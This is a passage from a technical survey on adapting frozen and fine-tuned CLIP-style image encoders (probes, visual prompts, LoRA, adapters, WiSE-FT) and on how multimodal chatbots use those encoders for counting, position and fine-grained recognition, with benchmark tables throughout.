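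How much weight should the text get? Bensaid and colleagues treat a class name as a noisy measurement of the class's centre. Let σ² be the variance of the images around that centre and τ² the variance of the text vector around it. The average x̄ₖ of n labelled images has variance σ²/n. Weighting both estimates by the inverse of their variance gives

$$\hat m_k=\frac{n\,\bar x_k+\kappa\,y_k}{n+\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

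The class name therefore counts as κ extra labelled images. Across ten datasets combined, the best κ was 4 for CLIP and 8 for the Perception Encoder. With κ = 4, the name gets 80% of the weight when there is one labelled image and 20% when there are 16. EuroSAT's class names must be worth fewer than four images, because even one labelled image per class gave better results than the names did in OpenAI's tests.

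A weighted average of this kind is still a weak classifier. Li and colleagues blended text vectors and image averages in a single ratio, and deliberately used the test labels to find the best ratio. They compared this unbeatable blend with LP++ and with CLAP, a probe from Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues that penalises moving too far from the text vectors. Neither probe used extra labels. These are the accuracies of a ViT-B/16 with 16 examples per class, in per cent:

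| Dataset | Zero-shot | Image averages only | Best blend | CLAP | LP++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 55.8 | 76.2 | 77.5 | 84.0 | 86.5 |
| DTD (textures) | 43.0 | 62.4 | 64.9 | 71.0 | 71.6 |
| Aircraft models | 24.8 | 40.7 | 41.7 | 45.7 | 45.4 |
| ImageNet | 68.1 | 65.2 | 72.2 | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| Pet breeds | 89.0 | 76.8 | 91.7 | 92.6 | 92.5 |
| Food101 | 88.7 | 84.1 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 89.9 |

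Adding the class names to the image averages improves results by only 1.3 points on EuroSAT, compared with 14.9 on pet breeds. CLIP matches pet breed names to images well, so 16 photographs of each breed cannot replace the names.

The probes do better than the blend because they can choose any direction in the vector space. Suppose two classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, and let u be the difference between their centres. A linear classifier that looks along the direction w separates them by

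$$m(w)=\frac{u^{\top}w}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}}$$

and its error rate falls as m rises. The best direction is Σ⁻¹u, which gives little weight to features that vary a lot within each class. For crops, the season might be one such feature. A blend can only move between the direction given by the image averages and the one given by the text. In Li and colleagues' measurements, it reached 55% of the best possible separation on average.

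### EuroSAT with 1 to 16 examples

Bensaid and colleagues collected published few-shot results for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and compared them with TASP, their own probe. TASP treats each class name as extra training examples and also penalises moving away from the text vectors. These are the EuroSAT accuracies in per cent:

| Examples per class | Labelled images in total | Best published result, CLIP ViT-B/16 | TASP, CLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv3 | TASP, large Perception Encoder |
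|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 83.4 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| 2 | 20 | 91.7 | 78.4 | 87.9 |
| 4 | 40 | 93.1 | 86.3 | 91.6 |
| 8 | 80 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 92.4 |
| 16 | 160 | 94.4 | 92.7 | 94.8 |

The published column takes the best of many methods separately for each row, so it looks better than any single method would. Some of those methods change CLIP's weights, and many used extra labels for tuning, whereas TASP uses the same settings for every dataset. Even so, the original CLIP encoder comes within half a point of the much newer Perception Encoder at 16 examples. On aircraft models, by contrast, the Perception Encoder leads by 82.3% to 69.0%. These results fit the view that the original CLIP already had good features for satellite images and mainly lacked the right class vectors.

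Differences between methods are small compared with differences between encoders. Bensaid and colleagues gave several methods the same vectors from the large Perception Encoder. With 16 examples, the averages over 11 datasets were 91.4% for TASP, 91.0% for LP++, 89.4% for CLAP and 88.6% for Tip-Adapter. With one example, LP++ averaged 83.0%, slightly below the zero-shot score of 83.8%, so a single labelled image can lower the score if the probe gives that image too much weight.

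Probes also train far faster than learned prompts. Training TASP on the combined vectors of the base-size Perception Encoder and DINOv3 took about 0.1 seconds per dataset, while training CoOp on the Perception Encoder took about half an hour.

### Where a new classifier cannot help

Most few-shot studies use the same 11 datasets, which include EuroSAT but not RESISC45 or PatchCamelyon, and none of them tests counting or distance. For the missing datasets and tasks, OpenAI's linear probes give a rough upper limit on the accuracy of CoOp and LP++, because both methods are also linear in the image features x. The limit is only approximate for Tip-Adapter, because its exponential makes it slightly nonlinear.

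The probes show plenty of room for improvement on RESISC45 and PatchCamelyon, but reliable counting seems unachievable without better features. Training on a handful of examples would probably give worse results than OpenAI's probes, because those used many more labels.

The results for left and right fit the same pattern. Koishigarina and colleagues also kept both encoders frozen, and their learned matrix improved results on the simple What's Up photographs. New text vectors should not help with the composite pictures, because the pooled vector contains little information about which object is on which side.

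### Changing the picture

A visual prompt is a pattern δ of pixel values that the software adds to every picture v before encoding it. With f for the image encoder and k for the right class, training looks for the pattern that minimises

$$L(\delta)=-\log\frac{e^{t\,f(v+\delta)\cdot y_k}}{\sum_j e^{t\,f(v+\delta)\cdot y_j}}$$

averaged over the labelled images. The pattern often takes the form of a border. One that is 30 pixels wide on a 224-pixel picture has 69,840 numbers to learn, more than eight times as many as CoOp.

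*Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models* (2022) compared visual prompts with linear probes on 12 datasets. With CLIP, visual prompts beat the probe by 1.1 points on EuroSAT, 15.4 on CLEVR and 23 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They beat text prompts alone by an average of 24 points. But with encoders trained only on images, visual prompts did about 40 points worse than a probe.

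The CLEVR result shows that a frozen model can do better than a linear probe on its ordinary image vector. The added pixels pass through every layer and can change which information reaches the pooled vector. They might also convert information that x already encodes nonlinearly into a form the text vectors can use. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

Training a visual prompt normally requires gradients from inside the model, which a company that offers its model only through an online interface does not provide. *BlackVIP* (2023) is a method for such models. It uses a small network to draw a pattern for each picture, and estimates how to improve that network from the model's outputs alone. If φ stands for the network's weights, the method shifts all of them at once by a small random step cΔ, then by the opposite step, and compares the losses:

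$$\hat g_i=\frac{L(\varphi+c\Delta)-L(\varphi-c\Delta)}{2c\,\Delta_i}$$

Each estimate takes only two evaluations of the loss, however many weights the network has. But the estimates are noisy, so training needs many queries. If the interface returns image vectors, LP++ is simpler because it can train on them without further queries.

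## Adapting CLIP by changing its weights

A new classifier on frozen vectors cannot recover what pooling has discarded. Changing the image encoder's weights can help, because it changes what reaches the pooled vector. The most direct method is full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight θ in small steps that lower the loss L on labelled images:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

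Here η is the learning rate. CLIP's ViT-B/16 has about 150 million weights, so it can easily memorise a few hundred training images instead of learning the task. Most few-shot methods therefore train far fewer parameters.

### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices. If z is the input to a layer, the output becomes

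$$h=Wz+\gamma BAz$$

where γ is a fixed scaling factor. Suppose W is 768 by 768 and the rank is 2. A then has 2 rows and B has 2 columns, so training adjusts 3,072 numbers in place of 589,824. A condenses the input into two numbers and B turns them into a change in the output, which can therefore move in only two directions. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as before. After training, the software can add γBA to W, and the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

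Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024), in *Low-Rank Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, applied rank-2 updates to the self-attention layers of both CLIP encoders. In each layer, they changed the three matrices that decide how strongly the vectors influence each other and what they pass on. For ViT-B/16 this comes to 184,320 trained numbers, about 0.12% of the model. Their method, CLIP-LoRA, uses the same settings and the prompt "a photo of a {}" for every dataset, so it needs no extra labels for tuning. These are the accuracies of ViT-B/16 in per cent:

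| Labelled images per class | EuroSAT | Aircraft models | ImageNet | Food101 | Average of 11 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5 | 24.7 | 66.7 | 86.1 | 65.1 |
| 1 | 72.3 | 30.2 | 70.4 | 84.3 | 72.5 |
| 4 | 84.9 | 37.9 | 71.4 | 82.7 | 77.4 |
| 16 | 92.1 | 54.7 | 73.6 | 84.2 | 83.0 |

With 16 images per class, the frozen-weight probe LP++ scored 86.5% on EuroSAT, 45.4% on aircraft and 74.8% on ImageNet. So changing the weights seems to help with satellite images and aircraft, but not with everyday objects. On Food101, CLIP-LoRA did worse than zero-shot CLIP in every row. Zanella and Ben Ayed suggest that the method lacks a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

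A low rank can also be too restrictive. Albert, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Higher Effective Rank in Parameter-efficient Fine-tuning using Khatri–Rao Product*, propose an update called KRAdapter, which builds each column j of the change from two short vectors:

$$\Delta W_j=\gamma\,(u_j\otimes v_j)$$

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of uⱼ by every entry of vⱼ. For a 768 by 768 matrix, vectors of 27 and 29 entries give 783 products, which the software cuts to 768. This takes 43,008 trained numbers, as many as LoRA at rank 28, but the resulting update can change the output in many more directions. Effective rank measures how evenly an update spreads over the possible directions. On ViT-B/32, it averaged 706 out of 768 for KRAdapter and 4.5 for LoRA.

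### Adapter layers

An adapter is a small network inserted into a frozen one. It compresses a vector, applies a nonlinear function σ, expands the result and adds it to the original vector:

$$z\mapsto z+s\odot\big(W_{up}\,\sigma(W_{down}\,z+b_1)+b_2\big)$$

The vector s scales each entry separately. If the adapter compresses 768 numbers to 8, it has 13,064 weights, not counting s. Because of σ, the software cannot merge the adapter into the neighbouring matrices as it can with LoRA, so the adapted model needs slightly more computation for each image.

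*Adapters Strike Back* (Steitz and Roth, 2024) compared four positions for adapters in a ViT-B/16 pretrained on labelled images from ImageNet-21k, not on captions. Adapters at the end of each layer did best, mainly because of the structured tasks, where they scored 59.1% on the validation images, compared with 57.2% to 57.7% for the other positions.

How the adapters were implemented mattered much more than where they were placed. Earlier papers had reported averages of 60.8% and 73.9% for adapters on VTAB, while Steitz and Roth's version reached 77.6%. The lowest figure is no better than the 61% they report for training only a linear classifier. They found several common mistakes in earlier code and stress that pixel values must be scaled the same way as in pretraining. Differences of one or two points between published methods may therefore have little to do with the methods themselves.

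### Fine-tuning with the original loss

Ordinary fine-tuning often replaces CLIP's text vectors with a new layer of class weights. That layer starts out untrained, and its early mistakes can disturb good image features. FLYP, short for "finetune like you pretrain", avoids the new layer by turning each label into a caption and continuing with CLIP's contrastive loss. If image i belongs to class kᵢ, the loss for a batch of n images is

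$$L=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_{k_i}}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_{k_j}}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_{k_i}}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_{k_i}}}\right)$$

Both encoders keep learning. Images of the same class have the same caption, so the loss treats some correct captions as wrong, as it does with repetitive X-ray reports. Here this is mostly harmless because the captions are identical. If m images in the batch are forests, the caption "a photo of a forest" appears m times, and the combined loss for these images is lowest when all m match the caption equally well. Telling one forest from another therefore doesn't lower the loss. X-ray reports differ in wording, so a model can lower the loss by using irrelevant details to tell them apart.

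### VTAB with 1,000 labels per task

VTAB-1k is a version of the benchmark with 1,000 labelled images per task, usually 800 for training and 200 for choosing settings. Many published tables use encoders that never saw captions, so they say nothing direct about CLIP. Albert and colleagues did test CLIP, training both encoders. The last two rows of this table come from Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Orthogonal Fine-Tuning with Principal Subspace Adaptation*, who used a ViT-B/16 pretrained without captions. All figures are accuracies in per cent:

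| Pretrained encoder | Method | Natural | Specialised | Structured | Average of the three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LoRA | 70.6 | 82.6 | 45.2 | 66.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | KRAdapter | 76.0 | 84.0 | 53.3 | 71.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Full fine-tuning | 75.7 | 83.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LoRA | 82.3 | 87.0 | 54.7 | 74.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | KRAdapter | 84.8 | 86.9 | 57.2 | 76.3 |
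| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Full fine-tuning | 83.2 | 87.4 | 58.3 | 76.3 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LoRA | 84.1 | 86.7 | 56.8 | 75.9 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | KRAdapter | 85.8 | 87.0 | 58.1 | 77.0 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | Full fine-tuning | 85.4 | 84.8 | 43.7 | 71.3 |
| ViT-B/16, not CLIP | LoRA | 78.9 | 84.4 | 52.2 | 71.8 |
| ViT-B/16, not CLIP | Full fine-tuning | 79.4 | 84.3 | 49.5 | 71.1 |

The structured tasks remain the hardest by a wide margin. Going from ViT-L/14 to the larger ViT-H/14 adds about one or two points with LoRA or KRAdapter. Full fine-tuning of ViT-H/14 does much worse, which may be a sign of overfitting. LoRA's poor structured result with ViT-B/32 comes mostly from one task, dSprites location, where it scored 36.8% and three other methods scored 78.5% to 82.2%.

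The group averages don't show two further problems with one of the four specialised tasks, grading diabetic eye disease. *LAION-5B* (2022), a paper that tested CLIP models on the VTAB tasks, notes that the most common class makes up 74% of the test images for this task. The adapted ViT-L/14 models scored between 72.8% and 74.7%, about the same as a program that always chooses that class. Accuracy on this task can also change for reasons unrelated to medicine. In *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning*, further training on ordinary image-text pairs from the web raised the zero-shot accuracy of one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models from 3.8% to 52.7%. Its mean per-class recall rose only from 20.2% to 28.7%, compared with 20% for guessing.

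The other problem is that Wu and colleagues calculated their published averages for full fine-tuning and LoRA differently. The full fine-tuning figure is the average of all 19 tasks, while the LoRA figure is the average of the three groups. These averages put full fine-tuning 4.0 points behind LoRA, but the gap is only 0.7 points when both are calculated the same way, as in the table.

Pretraining on captions seems to give no advantage on the structured tasks. The best methods reach 58% to 60% with CLIP's two larger encoders, about the same as Steitz and Roth's much smaller ViT-B/16 on validation images. On KITTI distance, LoRA scored 76.6% with Wu and colleagues' encoder but only 60.1% with CLIP's ViT-L/14. However, the training procedures differed. Albert and colleagues used SimCLR's image augmentations, which normally include random crops. If they did not adjust the augmentations for each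 task, some training images would have had the wrong label, because a crop can move a shape or make a car look closer.

Giving the encoder more information about layout may help. Candogan, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves*, multiply the attention scores by a mask M before the softmax:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\odot M\right)V$$

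Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values that each layer computes from its vectors. The mask M is built from several paths that wind through the picture, and its entry for two patches gets smaller as the distance between them along those paths grows. The mask adds less than 0.0015% to the number of weights. It raised average VTAB-1k accuracy by up to 4.7 points and accuracy on individual tasks by up to 8.7 points. These gains are for DeiT and DINO encoders, which learn without captions, so CLIP might benefit less or more.

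### How much of each gap closes

The share of the gap closed compares the gain from adaptation with the largest gain that one could reasonably expect:

$$\text{share closed}=\frac{\text{adapted}-\text{zero-shot}}{\text{reference}-\text{zero-shot}}$$

The reference model is the ResNet-50 that the VTAB researchers trained on all the labels in 2019. The adapted model is Albert and colleagues' ViT-L/14, trained using LoRA on 1,000 labels. Its ImageNet score before adaptation matches OpenAI's model, so the zero-shot scores are those of OpenAI's model, as measured in *LAION-5B* and, for KITTI, by Radford and colleagues. Three rows use the score for random guessing instead, because comparable zero-shot scores are missing and CLIP models score close to chance on these tasks.

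| Task | Zero-shot | LoRA, 1,000 labels | Reference | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR counts | 19.4 | 85.5 | 100.0 | 82% |
| dSprites location | 6.3 (guessing) | 74.0 | 100.0 | 72% |
| dSprites orientation | 6.3 (guessing) | 54.5 | 96.8 | 53% |
| SmallNORB azimuth | 5.6 (guessing) | 22.0 | 100.0 | 17% |
| SmallNORB elevation | 11.5 | 39.8 | 98.5 | 33% |
| KITTI distance | 23.1 | 60.1 | 81.0 | 64% |
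| PatchCamelyon (tissue) | 52.0 | 86.0 | 87.3 | 96% |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 62.6 | 95.4 | 98.8 | 91% |
| RESISC45 (aerial) | 63.4 | 91.8 | 96.1 | 87% |

Changing the weights makes the clearest difference in counting. On CLEVR counts, OpenAI's linear probe on the same encoder reached 57.8% with 2,000 labels, while LoRA reached 85.5% with 1,000. The encoder can therefore learn to put much better information about the number of objects into its pooled vector. However, the test scenes look just like the training scenes, so the result does not show that the model can count objects in photographs.

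There was little need to change the weights for tissue and satellite images, because OpenAI's probes on frozen features had already come within about two points of the reference on all three tasks, though with many more labels. Coming close to the reference also doesn't mean a task is solved, since on PatchCamelyon the reference itself is wrong on about one image in eight.

Judgements of viewpoint improve least. The best of the five methods that Albert and colleagues tried with ViT-L/14 scored only 26.5% on azimuth, which closes 22% of the gap. The reference network had 36,450 labelled images for this task, so the shortfall may be due to the number of labels as much as to CLIP. On KITTI, LoRA scored below the 64.7% that OpenAI's linear probe reached, so there is no sign that changing the weights improved CLIP's judgement of distance.

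The wording of class descriptions matters less when training can change the text encoder. Albert and colleagues described the dSprites classes with phrases about percentages of the horizontal axis and degrees of clockwise rotation, which web captions rarely contain. During training, the model can learn from the labelled images what such phrases mean.

### Specialist models and few labels

On EuroSAT, a few labels help more than specialist pretraining. With one labelled image per class, ten in total, CLIP-LoRA closes 48% of ViT-B/16's gap and reaches 72.3%, while GeoRSCLIP's largest model scored 67.5% without EuroSAT labels. Four images per class close 73% of the gap, and 16 close 87%. On RESISC45, the general ViT-L/14 reached 91.8% with 1,000 labels, about 22 per class, while Google's RS-SigLIP2MR scored 80.4% zero-shot.

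These comparisons give labels to only one of the models. A fairer test would compare a lightly tuned specialist model with a heavily tuned general one. In the closest evidence for satellite images, the two score about the same. The specialist SkyCLIP, used with frozen weights and labelled examples, scored 94.9% on EuroSAT and 91.0% on RESISC45. The general ViT-L/14, tuned with LoRA, scored 95.4% and 91.8%. The two tests may have used different numbers of labels, so differences this small mean little.

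The medical evidence is more limited. In Restrepo and colleagues' tests on retinal photographs, linear probes did better on the broader models than on the eye-specific ones. Training on eye images was therefore not an advantage in these tests, where both groups had light tuning. On PatchCamelyon, a general CLIP with 1,000 labels nearly matches the fully trained reference, so a specialist model has little room to do better. Neither result covers rare diseases, where labels are scarcest and medical pretraining might help more.

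The number of labels also affects how much of the model one should change. Albert and colleagues averaged results for CLIP's ViT-B/32 over 11 datasets. With one image per class, LoRA scored 60.9% and full fine-tuning 58.9%. With 16 images per class, LoRA scored 69.5% and full fine-tuning 75.5%. With all the labels, LoRA scored 77.5% and full fine-tuning 83.4%.

### Forgetting and changed conditions

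New weights affect every image the model processes, including those of classes it was not fine-tuned on. Albert and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet, kept the text vectors fixed and then tested the result on other collections. ImageNet-A contains photographs that mislead ordinary classifiers, ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and CIFAR-100 has a different list of classes. The accuracies are in per cent:

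| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketches | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 75.4 | 70.8 | 87.7 | 59.6 | 76.2 |
| with LoRA | 83.3 | 70.7 | 86.8 | 61.4 | 78.1 |
| with KRAdapter | 83.6 | 73.0 | 87.9 | 62.0 | 79.3 |
| with full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 68.1 | 86.0 | 60.3 | 75.7 |
| ViT-H/14, zero-shot | 77.9 | 59.4 | 89.3 | 66.5 | 84.7 |
| with LoRA | 83.7 | 56.8 | 85.6 | 64.4 | 79.9 |
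| with KRAdapter | 84.6 | 65.7 | 89.0 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| with full fine-tuning | 84.9 | 64.2 | 89.7 | 67.3 | 84.9 |

Training fewer weights, as LoRA does, does not always prevent forgetting. With LoRA, ViT-H/14 gained 5.7 points on ImageNet but lost accuracy on all four other collections, including 4.8 points on CIFAR-100. The published average still rose by 0.2 points because three of its seven test sets are versions of ImageNetV2, which imitates ImageNet's own test set. Without those three, the average falls by 3.3 points.

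KRAdapter holds up better, and Albert and colleagues link this partly to its smaller changes to the weights. But size alone cannot explain the difference. In ViT-L/14, full fine-tuning changed the attention weights least (a Frobenius norm of 1.0, versus 2.8 for KRAdapter and 6.6 for LoRA), yet it did worst on three of the four other collections and second worst on sketches.

Most few-shot tests would miss such losses. *GLAD* (2025) points out that CLIP-LoRA was evaluated mainly on test images of the same kind as its training images. Medical images carry this risk because pathology models already encode which hospital a slide comes from, and fine-tuning on slides from one hospital could make them rely on that information more.

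### Averaging old and new weights

WiSE-FT is a simple remedy that requires no further training. It takes a weighted average of every weight before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{old}+\lambda\,\theta_{new}$$

With λ = 0 the model is the original CLIP, and with λ = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. If fine-tuning changed the weights only a little, the scores change almost in proportion to λ, so the averaged model's scores are roughly a weighted average of the two models' scores. The averaged model can therefore be more accurate than either one when the two make different mistakes.

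For the fully fine-tuned ViT-L/14, the midpoint between the scores before and after fine-tuning is 80.2% on ImageNet and 69.4% on ImageNet-A. An averaged model is a real improvement only if it beats these midpoint scores. The user also has to choose λ, ideally with test images from the changed conditions, which may not be available. Averaging is less promising for counting or viewpoint, because the original CLIP is close to chance on those tasks and has little to contribute.

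For LoRA, the average has an especially simple form:

$$(1-\lambda)\,W+\lambda\,(W+\gamma BA)=W+\lambda\gamma BA$$

The user only has to reduce the scaling factor, which takes no extra storage. When an image's task is known in advance, the software can avoid this compromise by keeping one copy of CLIP and a separate small update for each task, and applying each update only to that task's images.

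## Language models that use the same kind of image encoder

Fine-tuning changes what reaches CLIP's pooled vector, but many chatbots bypass that vector and give the image encoder's patch features to a language model, which answers questions about the image in text. LLaVA and Qwen-VL use CLIP image encoders, according to *Multimodal Language Models See Better When They Look Shallower* (2025). Other models use SigLIP or DINOv2.

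These generative vision-language models help researchers find where information is lost. If a model with an unchanged CLIP encoder answers correctly, and could not have guessed the answer from the question, the patch features must contain the information. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the language model may have failed to use information that the features contain.

### From patches to an answer

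LLaVA-1.5 uses a ViT-L/14 for images 336 pixels wide, which it cuts into 576 patches. A small network called the connector turns each patch feature pⱼ into a vector zⱼ of the length that the language model uses for words:

$$z_j=W_2\,\sigma(W_1p_j+b_1)+b_2$$

Here σ is a nonlinear function. The language model receives the 576 vectors in order, along with the question, and writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time. LLaVA's developers kept CLIP's weights frozen and trained the connector and the language model.

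When asked whether a mug is to the left of a plate, the language model can use attention to pick out the patches showing each object and compare their places in the sequence. CLIP, by contrast, has to summarise the picture without any information about what the caption will mention.

### Pictures with nearly the same pooled vector

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) traced chatbots' visual mistakes to CLIP. They searched two image collections for pairs with a similarity above 0.95 between their CLIP vectors but below 0.6 between their DINOv2 vectors. They wrote questions about the visible differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. Their test, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly.

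LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%, about the same as guessing (25%). Only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than guessing, and GPT-4V was still more than 50 percentage points behind people, who answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Tong and colleagues sorted the questions into nine types, such as counting and orientation, and found a correlation above 0.7 between CLIP's and LLaVA-1.5's scores across those types. This may mean that some of LLaVA-1.5's errors come from its image encoder, but nine types are few, and some may be hard for any model.

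Alternating DINOv2's features with CLIP's raised the original LLaVA's MMVP score from 5.5% to 16.7%, but raised LLaVA-1.5's by only 3.3 points. The test favours DINOv2 because it includes only image pairs that DINOv2 can tell apart.

The pairs were selected using CLIP's pooled vectors, so the selection is also weak evidence about the patch features that LLaVA receives. Even vectors with a similarity above 0.95 can differ in useful ways, as the linear probes on mirrored photographs showed.

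### One encoder, two ways of reading it

Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, compared CLIP with generative models that use its frozen encoder. They scored each caption by the probability that the model would answer "Yes" when asked whether the picture showed it. On What's Up, the matched photographs of household objects, each model chose between two captions and had to be right about both photographs in a pair:

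| Relation | Guessing | CLIP ViT-L/14 | LLaVA-1.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right of a table or chair | 25.0% | 1.9% | 93.2% |
| On or under a table or chair | 25.0% | 23.3% | 52.4% |
| Left or right of another object | 25.0% | 10.8% | 97.1% |
| In front of or behind another object | 25.0% | 7.8% | 52.9% |

CLIP's encoder evidently keeps information about left and right in these photographs. On MMVP, LLaVA-1.5 scored 36.0% and CLIP scored 14.0% under the same scoring method, so LLaVA still failed on most of the pairs that Tong and colleagues had chosen.

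To find the reason, Li and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on LLaVA's training data with the image encoder frozen. This left its score for tables and chairs at 1.9%, and adding hard negatives lowered it to 1.0%. The patch features mattered much more. LLaVA scored 68.9% when trained with all of them and 8.7% when trained in the same way with only the class token. This suggests that pooling the image into the class token loses information the task needs, although the token may still contain the faint signal that linear probes found in other CLIP encoders.

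In another experiment, the researchers turned LLaVA into a CLIP-style model. It processed the picture together with a question, produced a single vector and compared that with caption vectors by cosine similarity. It scored 95.1% with the question and 0.0% without it. One vector and a similarity score can therefore distinguish left from right if the model receives the question before it summarises the picture. The drawback for image search is that the model has to process every image again for each new question.

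### Counting and position, stage by stage

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, reached a different conclusion about position. They trained linear probes on the output of the image encoder, the connector and the language model, and compared the probes' predictions with the models' written answers. The two tasks used computer-generated scenes from PaintSkills and involved counting one to four objects and choosing among left, right, above and below. Random guessing is right 25% of the time on both.

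| Model | Counting: probe on encoder | Counting: answer | Position: probe on encoder | Position: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 93.5% | 49.0% | 47.5% | 31.0% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 96.6% | 82.0% | 50.4% | 26.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 93.0% | 81.0% | 50.2% | 63.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 93.1% | 73.8% | 50.5% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 94.4% | 81.2% | 49.8% | 37.6% |

LLaVA-1.5's accuracy of 74.0% means that the patch features contain more information about position than the probes found. Chandhok and colleagues conclude instead that the encoder loses the arrangement of the objects and that LLaVA-1.5's language model partly makes up for the loss. But a language model cannot recover facts about a particular picture that are missing from its input. LLaVA-1.5 was not guessing from typical scenes either, since its underlying language model scored only 25.6% without the pictures.

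The likely explanation is that the probes used the average of the patch features, which discards their order. In the composite pictures described earlier, a pooled vector showed whether two objects were side by side or one above the other, but not which object was on the left or on top. A probe with only that information would pick the correct one of four relations half the time, which is close to the scores in the table. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) also warns that a poor result from averaged features in its own probes does not prove that the information is absent.

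With that correction, the three studies largely agree. Tong and colleagues selected pictures by their pooled vectors and Chandhok and colleagues probed averages, so both measured summaries of each image, while Li and colleagues let a language model use the patches separately.

For counting, the loss comes later, in the language model. Probes still reached 94.0% accuracy on the output of LLaVA-1.5's connector, but only 81.0% on the output of its 7B language model, which matches the accuracy of the model's written answers. The task is easy, however, and with up to four objects per image, a probe may partly measure how much of the picture the objects cover.

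Other studies also found that visual features contained information the language model failed to use. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), linear probes on CLIP features were at least 99.47% accurate on two tasks with simple drawings, one of which was judging whether two circles overlap, but the full models often got such questions wrong. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) found that probes could estimate the slant of a textured surface from Qwen2.5-VL's visual features (R² = 0.83), but the model's own answers were poor.

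### Specialist names

Replacing the similarity score with a language model can make recognition worse. In Chandhok and colleagues' tests, CLIP chose the right dog breed from a list 84.0% of the time, while LLaVA-1.5 7B did so 19.9% of the time. A probe after LLaVA's connector reached 88.7%, so the visual information needed to identify the breeds was available. Only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concerned dog breeds, which may be why the language model had not learned to connect the visual features with the breed names.

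Diagnoses could pose the same problem, because they rarely appear in ordinary training questions. Google's MedGemma, which combines MedSigLIP's image encoder with a language model, is trained on medical images and text. Chandhok and colleagues did not test medical images, so the loss on them may be larger or smaller than on dogs.

### Newer models and better training data

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* gave generative models the same What's Up and counting tests as CLIP:

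| Model | Position | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 11.1% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 28.4% | 64.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 37.6% | 47.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 61.7% | 48.9% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 47.1% | 84.6% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.3% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 90.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4% | 92.3% |

The best generative models of 2024 therefore no longer had trouble telling left from right in simple photographs. The two LLaVA models use the same encoder, so the 24-point difference in their position scores must come from the language model or its training.

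The form of the question also affects the score. LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 37.6% when it had to choose from a list of four captions, but 69.9% on the same collection when Li and colleagues asked about each caption separately.

More counting data helped only a little. LLaVA-1.5 13B's accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4% after fine-tuning on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. After fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary examples, 6.9% of which involved counting, its accuracy was 50.7%. The test has 507 images, so each score has a margin of error of about 4.3 points, and the 3.7-point advantage of the counting data may be due to chance. A stronger effect might require more than one training pass.

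### Characters and squares

Models that answer everyday spatial questions well can still be bad at exact locations. In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, Levental (2026) asked three chatbots to copy fifteen grids of 15 × 15 cells. One set of images showed the cells as characters, with "#" for filled and "." for empty. The other showed black and white squares. The scores are F1 for the filled cells, which combines the share of reported cells that are correct with the share of true cells that the model found:

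| Model | Characters | Squares | Squares containing 0 or 1 (three grids) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 79.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0% | 39.2% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8% | 28.7% | 85.7% |

On the squares, the models classified 66% to 73% of all cells correctly. About 27% of the cells were filled, so labelling every cell empty would have scored about 73%.

Levental suggests that the models use text recognition to locate things precisely. Characters also divide a solid black area into separate units, but that is probably not the main reason they help, since gridlines do the same and raised Claude's score only to 32.6%. The result cannot be attributed to CLIP-style training, because the three companies have not published full details of their image encoders. The test also used only a small set of grids, all drawn in one style.

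### Satellite images

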